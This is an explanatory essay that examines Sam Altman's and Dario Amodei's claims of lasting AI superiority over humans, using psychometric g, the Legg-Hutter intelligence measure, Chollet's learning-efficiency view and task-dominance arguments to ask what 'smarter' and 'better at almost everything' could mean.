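# Can any human be smarter than AI? Claims of permanent machine superiority, and what it would mean to beat almost all humans at almost all tasks

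## What exactly has been claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem, writing software or holding a conversation. Since 2025, the heads of two leading AI companies have made public claims about how these machines will compare with people. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that a child born today will never be smarter than AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that AI will soon be better than almost all humans at almost everything. The two claims differ in whom they cover, what they compare, and how anyone could find out that they were wrong.

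Both claims depend on a few terms. An AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is a trained program that produces text, code, images or actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models with one another or with people. School exams can serve as benchmarks. When the journalist Cleo Abram interviewed Altman in August 2025, she pointed out that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, already beat 90% of people on the standard American admissions tests. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman answered that such a system "clearly does not replicate a lot of what humans are good at doing", and he took this to reflect on the value of the tests.

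Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. OODA Loop's definition, for instance, requires the machine to handle many tasks without specific training for them. The declarations of September 2026 that AGI has arrived are only as clear as the definition each one uses. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across virtually all tasks or, as Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's goal, AI that could "far exceed humans in almost every field".

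### Altman: never smarter than AI

The first claim goes back at least to 6 January 2025, when Altman, about to become a father, appeared on Adam Grant's podcast *Re:Thinking*. "My kid is never gonna grow up being smarter than AI," he said, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter*. He did not present this as bad news. He thought that children would find it natural, that people would no longer prize "raw, intellectual horsepower" above other abilities, and that working out which questions to ask would matter more than answering them.

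He has repeated the claim many times since, in different wording. In June 2025, he said on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, "My kids will never be smarter than AI", as quoted by Freedman (2025) in *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*. In July he told the comedian Theo Von that his son would "never ever" be smarter than an AI and added "That will never happen", according to Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. In August he extended the claim beyond his own family, telling Abram, "A kid born today will never be smarter than AI ever." In September 2026, at a G20 ministerial meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, he made the claim about "a kid growing up today", according to the CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'*.

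So the claim has widened from one unborn child to a whole generation, but Altman has not always stated it with the same confidence. At the GITEX technology fair in Dubai in 2025, a moderator reminded him of his view that a child born that year was unlikely ever to be as smart as AI. Altman said only "I don't think he'll be smarter than AI", as TechRadar reported in *'A kid born in 2025 is unlikely to ever be as smart'*. That is an expectation, which is weaker than "that will never happen". It is probably fairest to read the claim as a forecast that he holds very firmly and sometimes states as a certainty.

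Taken literally, Altman's sentence covers only children. It leaves out today's adults and people born in 2060, who might have advantages that nobody born in 2025 has. But on *Re:Thinking* he also said that AI is "of course" smarter than "us", and he gave no sign that he expects a later generation to overtake it. The strongest version of the claim is therefore that no person, now or later, will be smarter than the best AI of that time. This is the version worth examining, because the weaker ones follow from it.

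Altman attaches a qualification that headlines tend to omit. On the OpenAI podcast, he immediately added that his children would "grow up vastly more capable than we grew up" and would be very good at using AI. On this view, a person can become more capable than their parents with AI's help and still not be smarter than the AI.

He had not always distinguished "smarter" from "more capable". In a Stanford session that Stanford eCorner published as *Smart AI and Society* (2024), he said that humans had become "dramatically smarter and more capable over time", and he credited society, which is smarter and more capable than any individual in it. If outside help makes a person smarter, then a child with a superb AI model at hand is very smart, and it is unclear what "smarter than AI" compares. The "never" claim makes sense only if it compares the AI with a person who doesn't have the AI's help.

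Altman's claims about present-day AI have also changed quickly. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, though he allowed that AI might still fail at some things people do easily (Fortune, 2025). He went further on 2 November 2026, on stage at Adipec, an oil and gas conference in Abu Dhabi, with the editor-in-chief of *The National*, which published Gnana's report *'No room for debate' over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). He said that AI still mostly fell short of the best scientists at the start of the year, but "now it's mostly smarter than them". The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) carries that quotation and also reports him saying that AI can now do many parts of white-collar jobs.

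Unlike the others, this last statement is about the present, so people can check it once someone settles what "mostly" means. It could mean smarter than most top scientists, smarter in most respects, or smarter on most occasions, and Altman did not say which.

### Amodei: almost all humans, almost everything

Amodei made the second claim in January 2025, in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that AI systems would be better than humans at almost everything, then immediately corrected this to "better than almost all humans at almost everything". He did not know whether that would happen in 2027, and said it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He added that AI systems would be "eventually better than all humans at everything, even robotics".

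Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"* has a headline that puts robotics inside a three-year deadline. But in Amodei's passage, which the article prints in full, the rough date applies to the first step, the one with two "almosts". The second step is dated only "eventually", so his claim would not be refuted if robots still could not clear a kitchen table in 2028.

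A year later he restated the claim in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, quotes him as writing that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most. He also writes in the essay that AI "more capable than everyone" may be only a year or two away. Both statements are bolder than the Davos version. "Almost everything" has become "essentially everything", and in the second statement "almost all humans" has become "everyone". He now expresses caution through the "may" and through the condition that progress continues, which he says is not certain.

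The essay also describes what he has in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to suppose that around 2027 some 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to consider what a national security adviser would make of it. He offers this as a way to think about danger, so the 50 million should not be read as a forecast. But it does show that he is thinking of ability at the top of the human range, well above that of a competent office worker.

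Altman and Amodei both sell the technology they describe. OpenAI announced partnerships with the technology group G42 and with Abu Dhabi's state oil company at the same event where Altman ranked AI above the scientists, and Amodei himself writes that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter*, treats such talk as an odd form of marketing but concedes that OpenAI's much-mocked boast of "PhD-level" models has since come true, "sort of". Other critics accept the claim but complain about the tone. *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, thanks Altman for saying that products will be far smarter than today's children and then asks him to take his own words to heart. A seller's interest is a good reason to give no weight to the bare assertion, but finding out whether it is true requires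 looking at the machines.

### Turing and Good

Neither idea is new. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought that once they had got started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control, but he gave no date.

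In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, turned the thought into a definition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This covers all people and all intellectual activities, not "almost all", but it leaves out physical work, which Amodei's later step includes.

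Good then pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The usual term now is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the research that produces better AI. Altman's test for superintelligence is close to this idea. He told Abram that he would call a system superintelligent if it did better AI research than the whole OpenAI research team and could also run the company better than he does.

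The claim about "never" relies heavily, if tacitly, on Good's argument. Machines could get ahead of humans without staying ahead, and the obvious reason to expect a permanent lead is that machines which improve machines will keep extending it. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It follows only if machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and he did not show that they would. He also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

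### How the two claims differ

A little notation makes the difference plain. Let M(t) be the intelligence of the best AI at time t, and H(t) that of the smartest person alive at that time, both on some common scale. Altman's claim at full strength is that from some date onward

M(t) ≥ H(t) for every later t.

Amodei claimed at Davos that at some date T, in 2027 or not very long after, the best AI will do better than almost every person on almost every task. He compares AI and people one task at a time, so his claim doesn't require a common scale.

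The first claim would be false if even one person were smarter than the best AI at any point in the next thousand years. The second allows for many such people. If "almost all" means 99 in every 100, roughly 80 million people could beat AI at each task, and on some tasks people could win outright. But only the second claim can be shown false by a set date. If AI is still behind in 2035, Altman can defend the first by saying that the child is only ten.

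Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose AI surpasses nearly everyone at nearly everything in 2028, but people with altered genes or implanted electronics overtake it in 2070. Amodei would be right, and the strongest version of Altman's claim would be wrong. Or suppose progress slows badly and AI takes the lead only in 2042, but keeps it permanently. Amodei's date would be far off, but the child born in 2025 would still never be smarter than AI.

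### What "never" requires

For Altman's claim to be true in any interesting sense, four things have to hold.

1. "Smarter" must pick out an ordering that ranks people and machines together. Without one, the claim is either meaningless or too easy. Suppose that A is smarter than B only when A is at least as good at everything and better at something. Then no child will ever be smarter than AI, but no child is smarter than a pocket calculator either, since nobody can match its arithmetic. To say something worth disputing, one needs a ranking that weighs strengths against weaknesses, and people may disagree about the weights.

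2. AI must actually take the lead. It need not have had it when Altman spoke. In the same interview in which he said "never" and "ever", he described AI as superhuman on one-minute tasks and "a long way" from managing tasks that take an expert a thousand hours. A child born in 2025 turns 18 in 2043, so on the narrow reading the machines have until about then to get ahead.

3. The machines must keep what they have gained. A child born in 2025 may well live past 2100, and the full-strength claim has no end date at all. AI models run on chips, electricity and the permission of governments. A long war or a strictly enforced ban could leave the best working AI weaker than it had been, and the lead could disappear without any person becoming smarter.

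4. People must be unable to catch up. This concerns the other side of the comparison: drugs, genetic selection, brain implants, or some closer joining of person and machine. The last of these is awkward for the claim, because Altman has himself talked about a "merge" with AI. If a person and an AI model became one thinker, someone would have to decide whether its intelligence counted for the human side or the machine side before "never smarter" could be true or false of it.

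## What does it mean to call a machine smarter than a person?

Altman's claim that no child will ever be smarter than AI requires a scale that can rank both. In everyday life, a rough idea of who is quick and who is slow is enough, because people mostly compare people, who have much the same senses and blind spots. Machines have different blind spots. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to define "smarter" precisely enough to cover both people and machines, but their definitions can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

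### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes mentally. Later researchers have found the same pattern many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

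Spearman attributed this to a single general ability, which psychologists write as *g*. They measure it with factor analysis, which calculates the one number per person that best explains how the scores vary together. In human samples this number accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. Narrower abilities, such as spatial skill or short-term memory, account for much of the rest.

There are good reasons to take *g* seriously. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that measures of *g* from independently developed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts school results, performance at work and health. But Krakauer also separates psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, which would be a real mental capacity that causes those scores. The summary can exist without the capacity. If every test draws on many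 small mental processes, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even if no single capacity affects them all.

IQ, which grew out of these tests, doesn't extend to machines in any simple way because, as Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence*, an IQ is always a person's standing relative to some group. Psychologists set the average at 100. If AI models joined the group, every person's IQ would shift whenever a company released a new model.

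### A general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac ran the same analysis on machines, with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They started in March 2024 with results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and scores, and had 591 left after removing near-copies. The 12 tests covered arithmetic word problems, reading, history, law, medicine and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, a stronger pattern than in people.

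Other researchers have since found much the same with newer models. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single component explained 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75%. The figure was only about half the variation in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That analysis covered more varied benchmarks and estimated many missing scores. These percentages come from different methods and sets of tests, so they don't establish a trend.

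The most careful and most recent analysis is *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). It uses a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, in which 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, and the others cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. A standard rule for deciding how many factors to keep selected one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

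But a single score misses some differences between models' abilities. Zhu tried to predict each work benchmark from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, though three factors did worse than a single score under a different family of prediction methods. Earlier research that Zhu cites found three factors in one set of models and eight in another, partly because the rules for when to stop adding factors differed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places AI models on a single capability scale, allows that one model may be ahead in coding and behind in understanding images.

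Besides the general component, Epoch AI's analysts found a weak second one, which favoured models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but rather poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the results said "it's Claude", and the top five models on this component were all Anthropic's.

### Why the machine factor may mean something else

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A general factor in AI models could arise in a similar way, because engineers build each new model to beat the last one, so later models are better at nearly everything. Human test-takers don't form a sequence in which each one improves on the last.

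Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by subtracting what a model's release date would predict. Krakauer's 90% fell to 77%. Zhu's 74.5% fell to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points. A general factor remained in both cases, so release date does not fully explain it. The correction may also remove too much, since some of what changes with release date is real improvement.

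The factor is strong partly because the scores contain little random error, which would weaken the correlations. Ilić and Gignac point out that AI models don't get tired or nervous, and that benchmarks often have hundreds of questions. When they looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. They also had no tests of spatial ability, and including some would probably have weakened the factor further. They left open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has learned the syllabus thoroughly.

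Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The difference matters for Amodei's "almost everything" because in a deep world, a model that outdoes people on the tasks researchers have tested will probably outdo them on the untested ones too. In a contingent world, somebody has to work on each further skill.

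Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and this didn't also make its models outstanding at mathematics. Krakauer's results point the same way, though the samples are very small. The general component explained 92% of the variation among seven models from the year to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months, which Krakauer reads as a sign that companies had begun to specialise. However, Epoch AI has also found that benchmarks from different categories correlate nearly as strongly (0.68, at the median) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79), so the question remains open.

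Even in the deep world, though, the factor would only rank AI models against one another. Dogs that run well may also swim well, and the same may be true of people, but that doesn't mean there is a single answer to whether dogs are more athletic than people. Similarly, *g* only ranks people against one another, and neither factor puts people and AI models on a common scale.

### The Legg-Hutter score

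Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, wanted a measure that would apply to anything at all that acts, whether a person, a fly or a program. They began with an informal idea, that intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

The symbols stand for the following:

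- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
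- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Their example is a test question that shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but people answer 10, and are marked correct, because adding 2 each time is a simpler rule.

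The score gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in all the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. They expected a person to do well in very simple environments, but thought people might score no better than some learning programs because much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

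No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Practical tests can only approximate it, some more closely than others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses the same theory to describe the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. The continuum ends at AIXI, a hypothetical agent with the highest possible score.

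*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the weights let environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore excel in complex environments and barely raise its score.

### How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

The choice of reference machine, which is like the choice of a programming language, creates a worse difficulty. A maze that takes pages to describe in one language takes only a few characters in a language with a built-in command for drawing mazes.

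Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze. On one reference machine the coin game has complexity 3 and the maze has complexity 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the coin game and 0.2 in the maze. Agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and B's is 0.6/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.106, so A is more intelligent by this measure. On another reference machine the two complexities might be swapped, and B would then score higher.

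| Reference machine | Weight of coin game | Weight of maze | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game simpler | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.106 |
| Maze simpler | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.144 |

Now B wins easily. Neither agent has changed, and neither has either game.

Legg and Hutter knew about this in 2007. They defended their measure with a theorem that changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. A fixed number of bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but it matters more here. In the example, a shift of only two bits in each complexity changed each weight by a factor of four, which was enough to change the result.

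Eight years later Hutter helped to show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed reference machines that give enormous weight to a world where any agent that departs from a certain fixed behaviour never gets a reward again. With such a machine, any behaviour that a program can produce, even pressing the same button for ever, can score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI could score close to the minimum if it was designed for a different reference machine. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

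The usual reply is that these reference machines are perverse and nobody would choose one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which predates the 2015 result, offers some evidence for this. It built a practical test by drawing random programs from a very simple reference machine, the first and only one tried, and got sensible results. Small modifications to the machine left the results much the same. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) grants that a machine can be chosen so that any given environment almost completely determines an agent's score. It mentions a remedy that Legg and Hutter had suggested, which is to use the machine with the fewest internal states.

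Choosing the smallest machine would at least be a rule, but nobody has shown that it is the fair choice. Other fixes tend to leave the choice of machine open. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "symmetric" set of weights under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. This gives the scale a sensible midpoint, but it doesn't determine how much mazes should count relative to coin games. Another option is to average over all reference machines, but according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), this produces the same sets of weights that single machines already provide.

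A subtler reply is that the starting weights stop mattering as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out the result behind this reply, which is that two predictors with different reference machines come to agree as they see more data. But the Legg-Hutter score uses the weights as they stand before any data arrive, so the choice of weights still affects the score. Data may also fail to correct an agent that chooses its own actions. If it starts out convinced that leaving its room means disaster, it will never leave, and so will never learn otherwise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still accepts that a bad choice of weights can keep AIXI from ever acting well.

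The replies make it reasonable to trust the score when one agent beats another almost everywhere, because every reference machine that anyone would seriously propose will rank the two in the same order. They don't help when two agents have very different strengths, as people and AI models do.

### Chollet: how fast does it learn?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that scores of this kind measure the wrong thing. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. This means how much skill an agent gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it already knew and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. The reasoning, as Krakauer summarises it, is that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, and skill produced this way is no evidence of an ability to reason about anything else.

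The two approaches can easily lead to different conclusions. For example, a program might play a million practice games of a new board game and then win 90% of its matches against a standard opponent, while a person plays 20 practice games and wins 60%. By task score, the program is better, and it is the right choice for anyone who needs to win a match tomorrow. By Chollet's measure, the person is very likely more intelligent, because they reached most of the program's win rate with a tiny fraction of the practice. The person may also be the better choice if the rules change.

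Allowing for prior knowledge makes this measure fair but hard to apply. The person came to the board game with decades of experience and a brain that evolution had shaped. An AI model comes with its training, which may have included thousands of similar games. Comparing their efficiency requires deciding how much of this background to count as experience, and there is no obvious way to weigh a childhood against a few trillion words of text. Chollet's answer was to build the ARC-AGI series, puzzles that need very little background knowledge.

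On this account, benchmark scores alone can't establish Altman's claim, because an AI model could beat every living person on every existing benchmark and still be less smart than a ten-year-old who needed far less practice to learn something new. Amodei's claim is mostly about being better at tasks, so it doesn't depend on how the machine acquired its skills.

### Does general intelligence exist at all?

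Some researchers doubt that there is a general intelligence to measure. Their doubt comes partly from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems show that no method of learning or searching is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a predictor sees the first three digits of each of the 16 possible four-digit binary sequences and guesses the fourth. Each three-digit opening is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly 8 cases out of 16. A rule that continues the pattern does no better than one that breaks it.

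The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems are patternless noise. The real world has plenty of pattern, and in such a world some learners do better than others. The theorems rule out only a ranking of general intelligence that is based on no assumption about which problems matter. The Legg-Hutter score is based on such an assumption, because it gives simpler environments more weight.

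Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI models, draws the stronger conclusion that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people. This led to a public exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun wrote with three co-authors, sets out both sides.

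They argue that people evolved to be good at what survival required, and feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't see what they are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They say he isn't good at chess compared with a cheap chess program, and only seems good because other people are much worse.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he and Elon Musk think a human brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so a real person can handle only a tiny part of the possible problems.

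Hassabis may well be right about brains, but his sense of "general" doesn't help decide who is smarter. Given unlimited time and memory, an old home computer is also general in that sense, as is everything else that can run any program, and an ability they all have equally can't be used to rank them. LeCun is talking about finite agents, and the people and machines we're comparing are finite. He shows that people aren't good at everything conceivable, but not that "smarter" is meaningless over the range of things people care about. The Carlsen example depends on the word having a meaning for chess.

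Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will win because an agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each one. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could be excellent at everything imaginable, but it is a weak objection to Amodei's claim. People do a finite number of tasks, and a machine may have a far larger energy budget than a person. The "machine" could also be a collection of specialists.

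They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. An AI would have it if it could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also learn to do useful things that people can't. Like Chollet, they emphasize learning, and they want to measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new tasks. A machine might therefore qualify while still lacking many skills, if it could acquire them fast.

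The weak point is the word "important", because the set of important tasks keeps growing and people disagree about what belongs in it. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar criticism of OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that testing this would take an ever-growing set of tasks.

According to *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a claim that some AI is generally intelligent must specify four things: which tasks count, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and what resources the AI may use. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined, which is worse than false. Calling an AI "human-level" doesn't specify them, because people differ enormously in talent, schooling and the tools they have.

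Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an AI from counting as general. This is less alarming than it sounds, because any pass mark has the same effect on borderline cases. If the definition requires success on 95% of tasks and an AI manages exactly 95%, adding a few more tasks of a kind it fails will put it below the threshold. A comparison between two agents is less sensitive to the mix of tasks, unless their scores are close. If every task is scored between 0 and 1, and A leads B by 0.2 on average, at least a tenth of the tasks would have to be replaced to erase the lead.

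### What survives: dominance

There is one case in which nobody has to argue about weights. It is the strict sense of "smarter" from the pocket-calculator example, with A at least as good as B at every task on a list and better at one or more. A then dominates B, and for any weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, the gap between their overall scores is

w₁ × (A's lead on task 1) + w₂ × (A's lead on task 2) + …

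and no term in the sum is below zero. A can't come out behind, and comes out ahead whenever a task on which it is better has any weight at all. Dominance also survives changes in how one marks the tasks. It makes no difference whether a chess result is a percentage of wins or a rating, provided that better play gets a higher number.

Without dominance, the overall ranking depends on the weights. In the earlier example, A leads by 0.3 in the coin game and B leads by 0.8 in the maze. If the coin game has a share w of the total weight, A is ahead only when 0.3w is greater than 0.8(1 − w), or when w is above about 73%. One reference machine gave the coin game 80% and the other gave it 20%, so A is ahead under the first and B under the second.

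One agent can dominate another only over a limited set of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, however stupid the other is. Whenever two agents would act differently, some possible environment rewards one and punishes the other for that difference. Dominance is at least possible over the tasks that people actually do, but an AI model that can't do one of them, such as folding a shirt, doesn't dominate people.

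It can be fairly safe to call an AI smarter than a person even if it doesn't beat them at every task. Suppose it beats them on 99 tasks out of 100 and loses on the last one, always by the same margin. The person is then smarter only if that one task gets more than half of the total weight. Some people would give that much weight to looking after a child, but few would give it to long division.

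## What would it take to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks?

Amodei's claim doesn't require a common scale of intelligence, but anyone checking it has to decide which people and tasks count and what "better" means. Depending on those decisions, the standard can be one that AI models passed in 2022, at least on technical questions, or one that no human could meet.

### Which humans

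Beating almost all humans at a specialized task is easy, because almost all of them have close to no skill at it. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a surgeon. In a town of 1,000 adults, two of them surgeons, a surgical robot could be better than the other 998 people but worse than both surgeons, and no sensible patient would let it operate. The same is true of flying an airliner or translating from Hungarian.

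*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compares an AI only with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, from 2026, instead proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults. The choice of group matters little for abilities nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation, but it matters a great deal for surgery, which most adults can't perform.

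*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap is. It uses technical and scientific benchmarks to put groups of people on the same scale as AI models:

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Capable all-rounder | 1.54 |
| Subject expert | 2.54 |
| Panel of subject experts | 2.97 |
| Elite performer, such as a Fields medallist | 4.53 |

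The best AI models passed the average person in late 2022. Subject experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, so comparing AI with experts instead of the average person moves the date AI caught up by more than two years. Elite performers are as far above subject experts as subject experts are above the average person. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, which scored 2.81, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

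Even "people with the skill" needs a precise definition. Beating 99% of everyone who has ever finished a marathon is much easier than beating 99% of professional runners, though both groups can run marathons.

### Which tasks, and what counts as better

Whether an AI model can do "almost all tasks" depends partly on how one divides up the work. Suppose a care worker spends half the day on paperwork and half on physical care, and an AI model can do only the paperwork. If the list has nine kinds of paperwork and one item called "physical care", the AI can do 90% of the tasks. If it has one item called "paperwork" and nine kinds of physical care, such as lifting, washing and dressing, the AI can do 10%. Weighting the tasks by hours gives 50% either way, but weighting by paid hours leaves out all unpaid work, including bringing up one's own children.

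The biggest decision is whether to include physical work. Morris and colleagues leave it out, saying that physical skills make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. Their definition does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

"Better" can also mean several things. An AI model might draft a better contract than a typical lawyer 95 times out of 100, and forget the payment clause the other five times. Its contracts may well be better on average, but a client who can't check the contract would be wise to choose the lawyer. Small differences in reliability also grow over a long job. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 95%.

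Whether an AI is better than a person also depends on how much speed and cost matter. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, found that OpenAI's Astra model did nothing he couldn't do on his own, but did it faster. Someone with a deadline tonight would call that better, while someone judging only the finished work would not. Similarly, few buyers would care that an answer is slightly better than a person's if it costs a thousand times as much.

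Finally, the comparison depends on whether the person has tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the person should have them, and suggest that it may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the driver it would realistically replace.

### A hundred people and a hundred tasks

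Suppose everyone has agreed on all of this and that "almost all" means 99 in 100. With 100 people and 100 tasks, there are 10,000 comparisons between a person and the machine. If the machine wins 9,900 of them, its 100 losses can be spread across the people and tasks in very different ways.

Across 100 tasks, the machine might lose to one person at each task, and to a different person each time. Maria tunes pianos better than the machine, Tom is better at cross-examining witnesses, and so on. Each person loses to the machine at the other 99 tasks, so nobody matches it overall. But people as a group would still be ahead at every task, so an employer who cared only about quality, and could always find the right person, would never use the machine.

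Or it might lose all 100 comparisons to Maria and beat the other 99 people at everything. Maria is then smarter than the machine however one weights the tasks, and Altman's claim is false as long as she keeps her lead. This would matter less to the economy than to the argument, because Maria can do only one person's work, and most of the jobs would still go to the machine or to people worse than it.

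The third possibility is that everybody beats the machine at the same task, and it beats everybody at the other 99. How much the machine can do alone then depends on what the remaining task is. If it is folding laundry, laundries still need people but most offices don't. If it is remembering what a customer said last month, it may be part of nearly every job, and a machine that is better than every human at 99% of tasks might be unable to do any job from start to finish.

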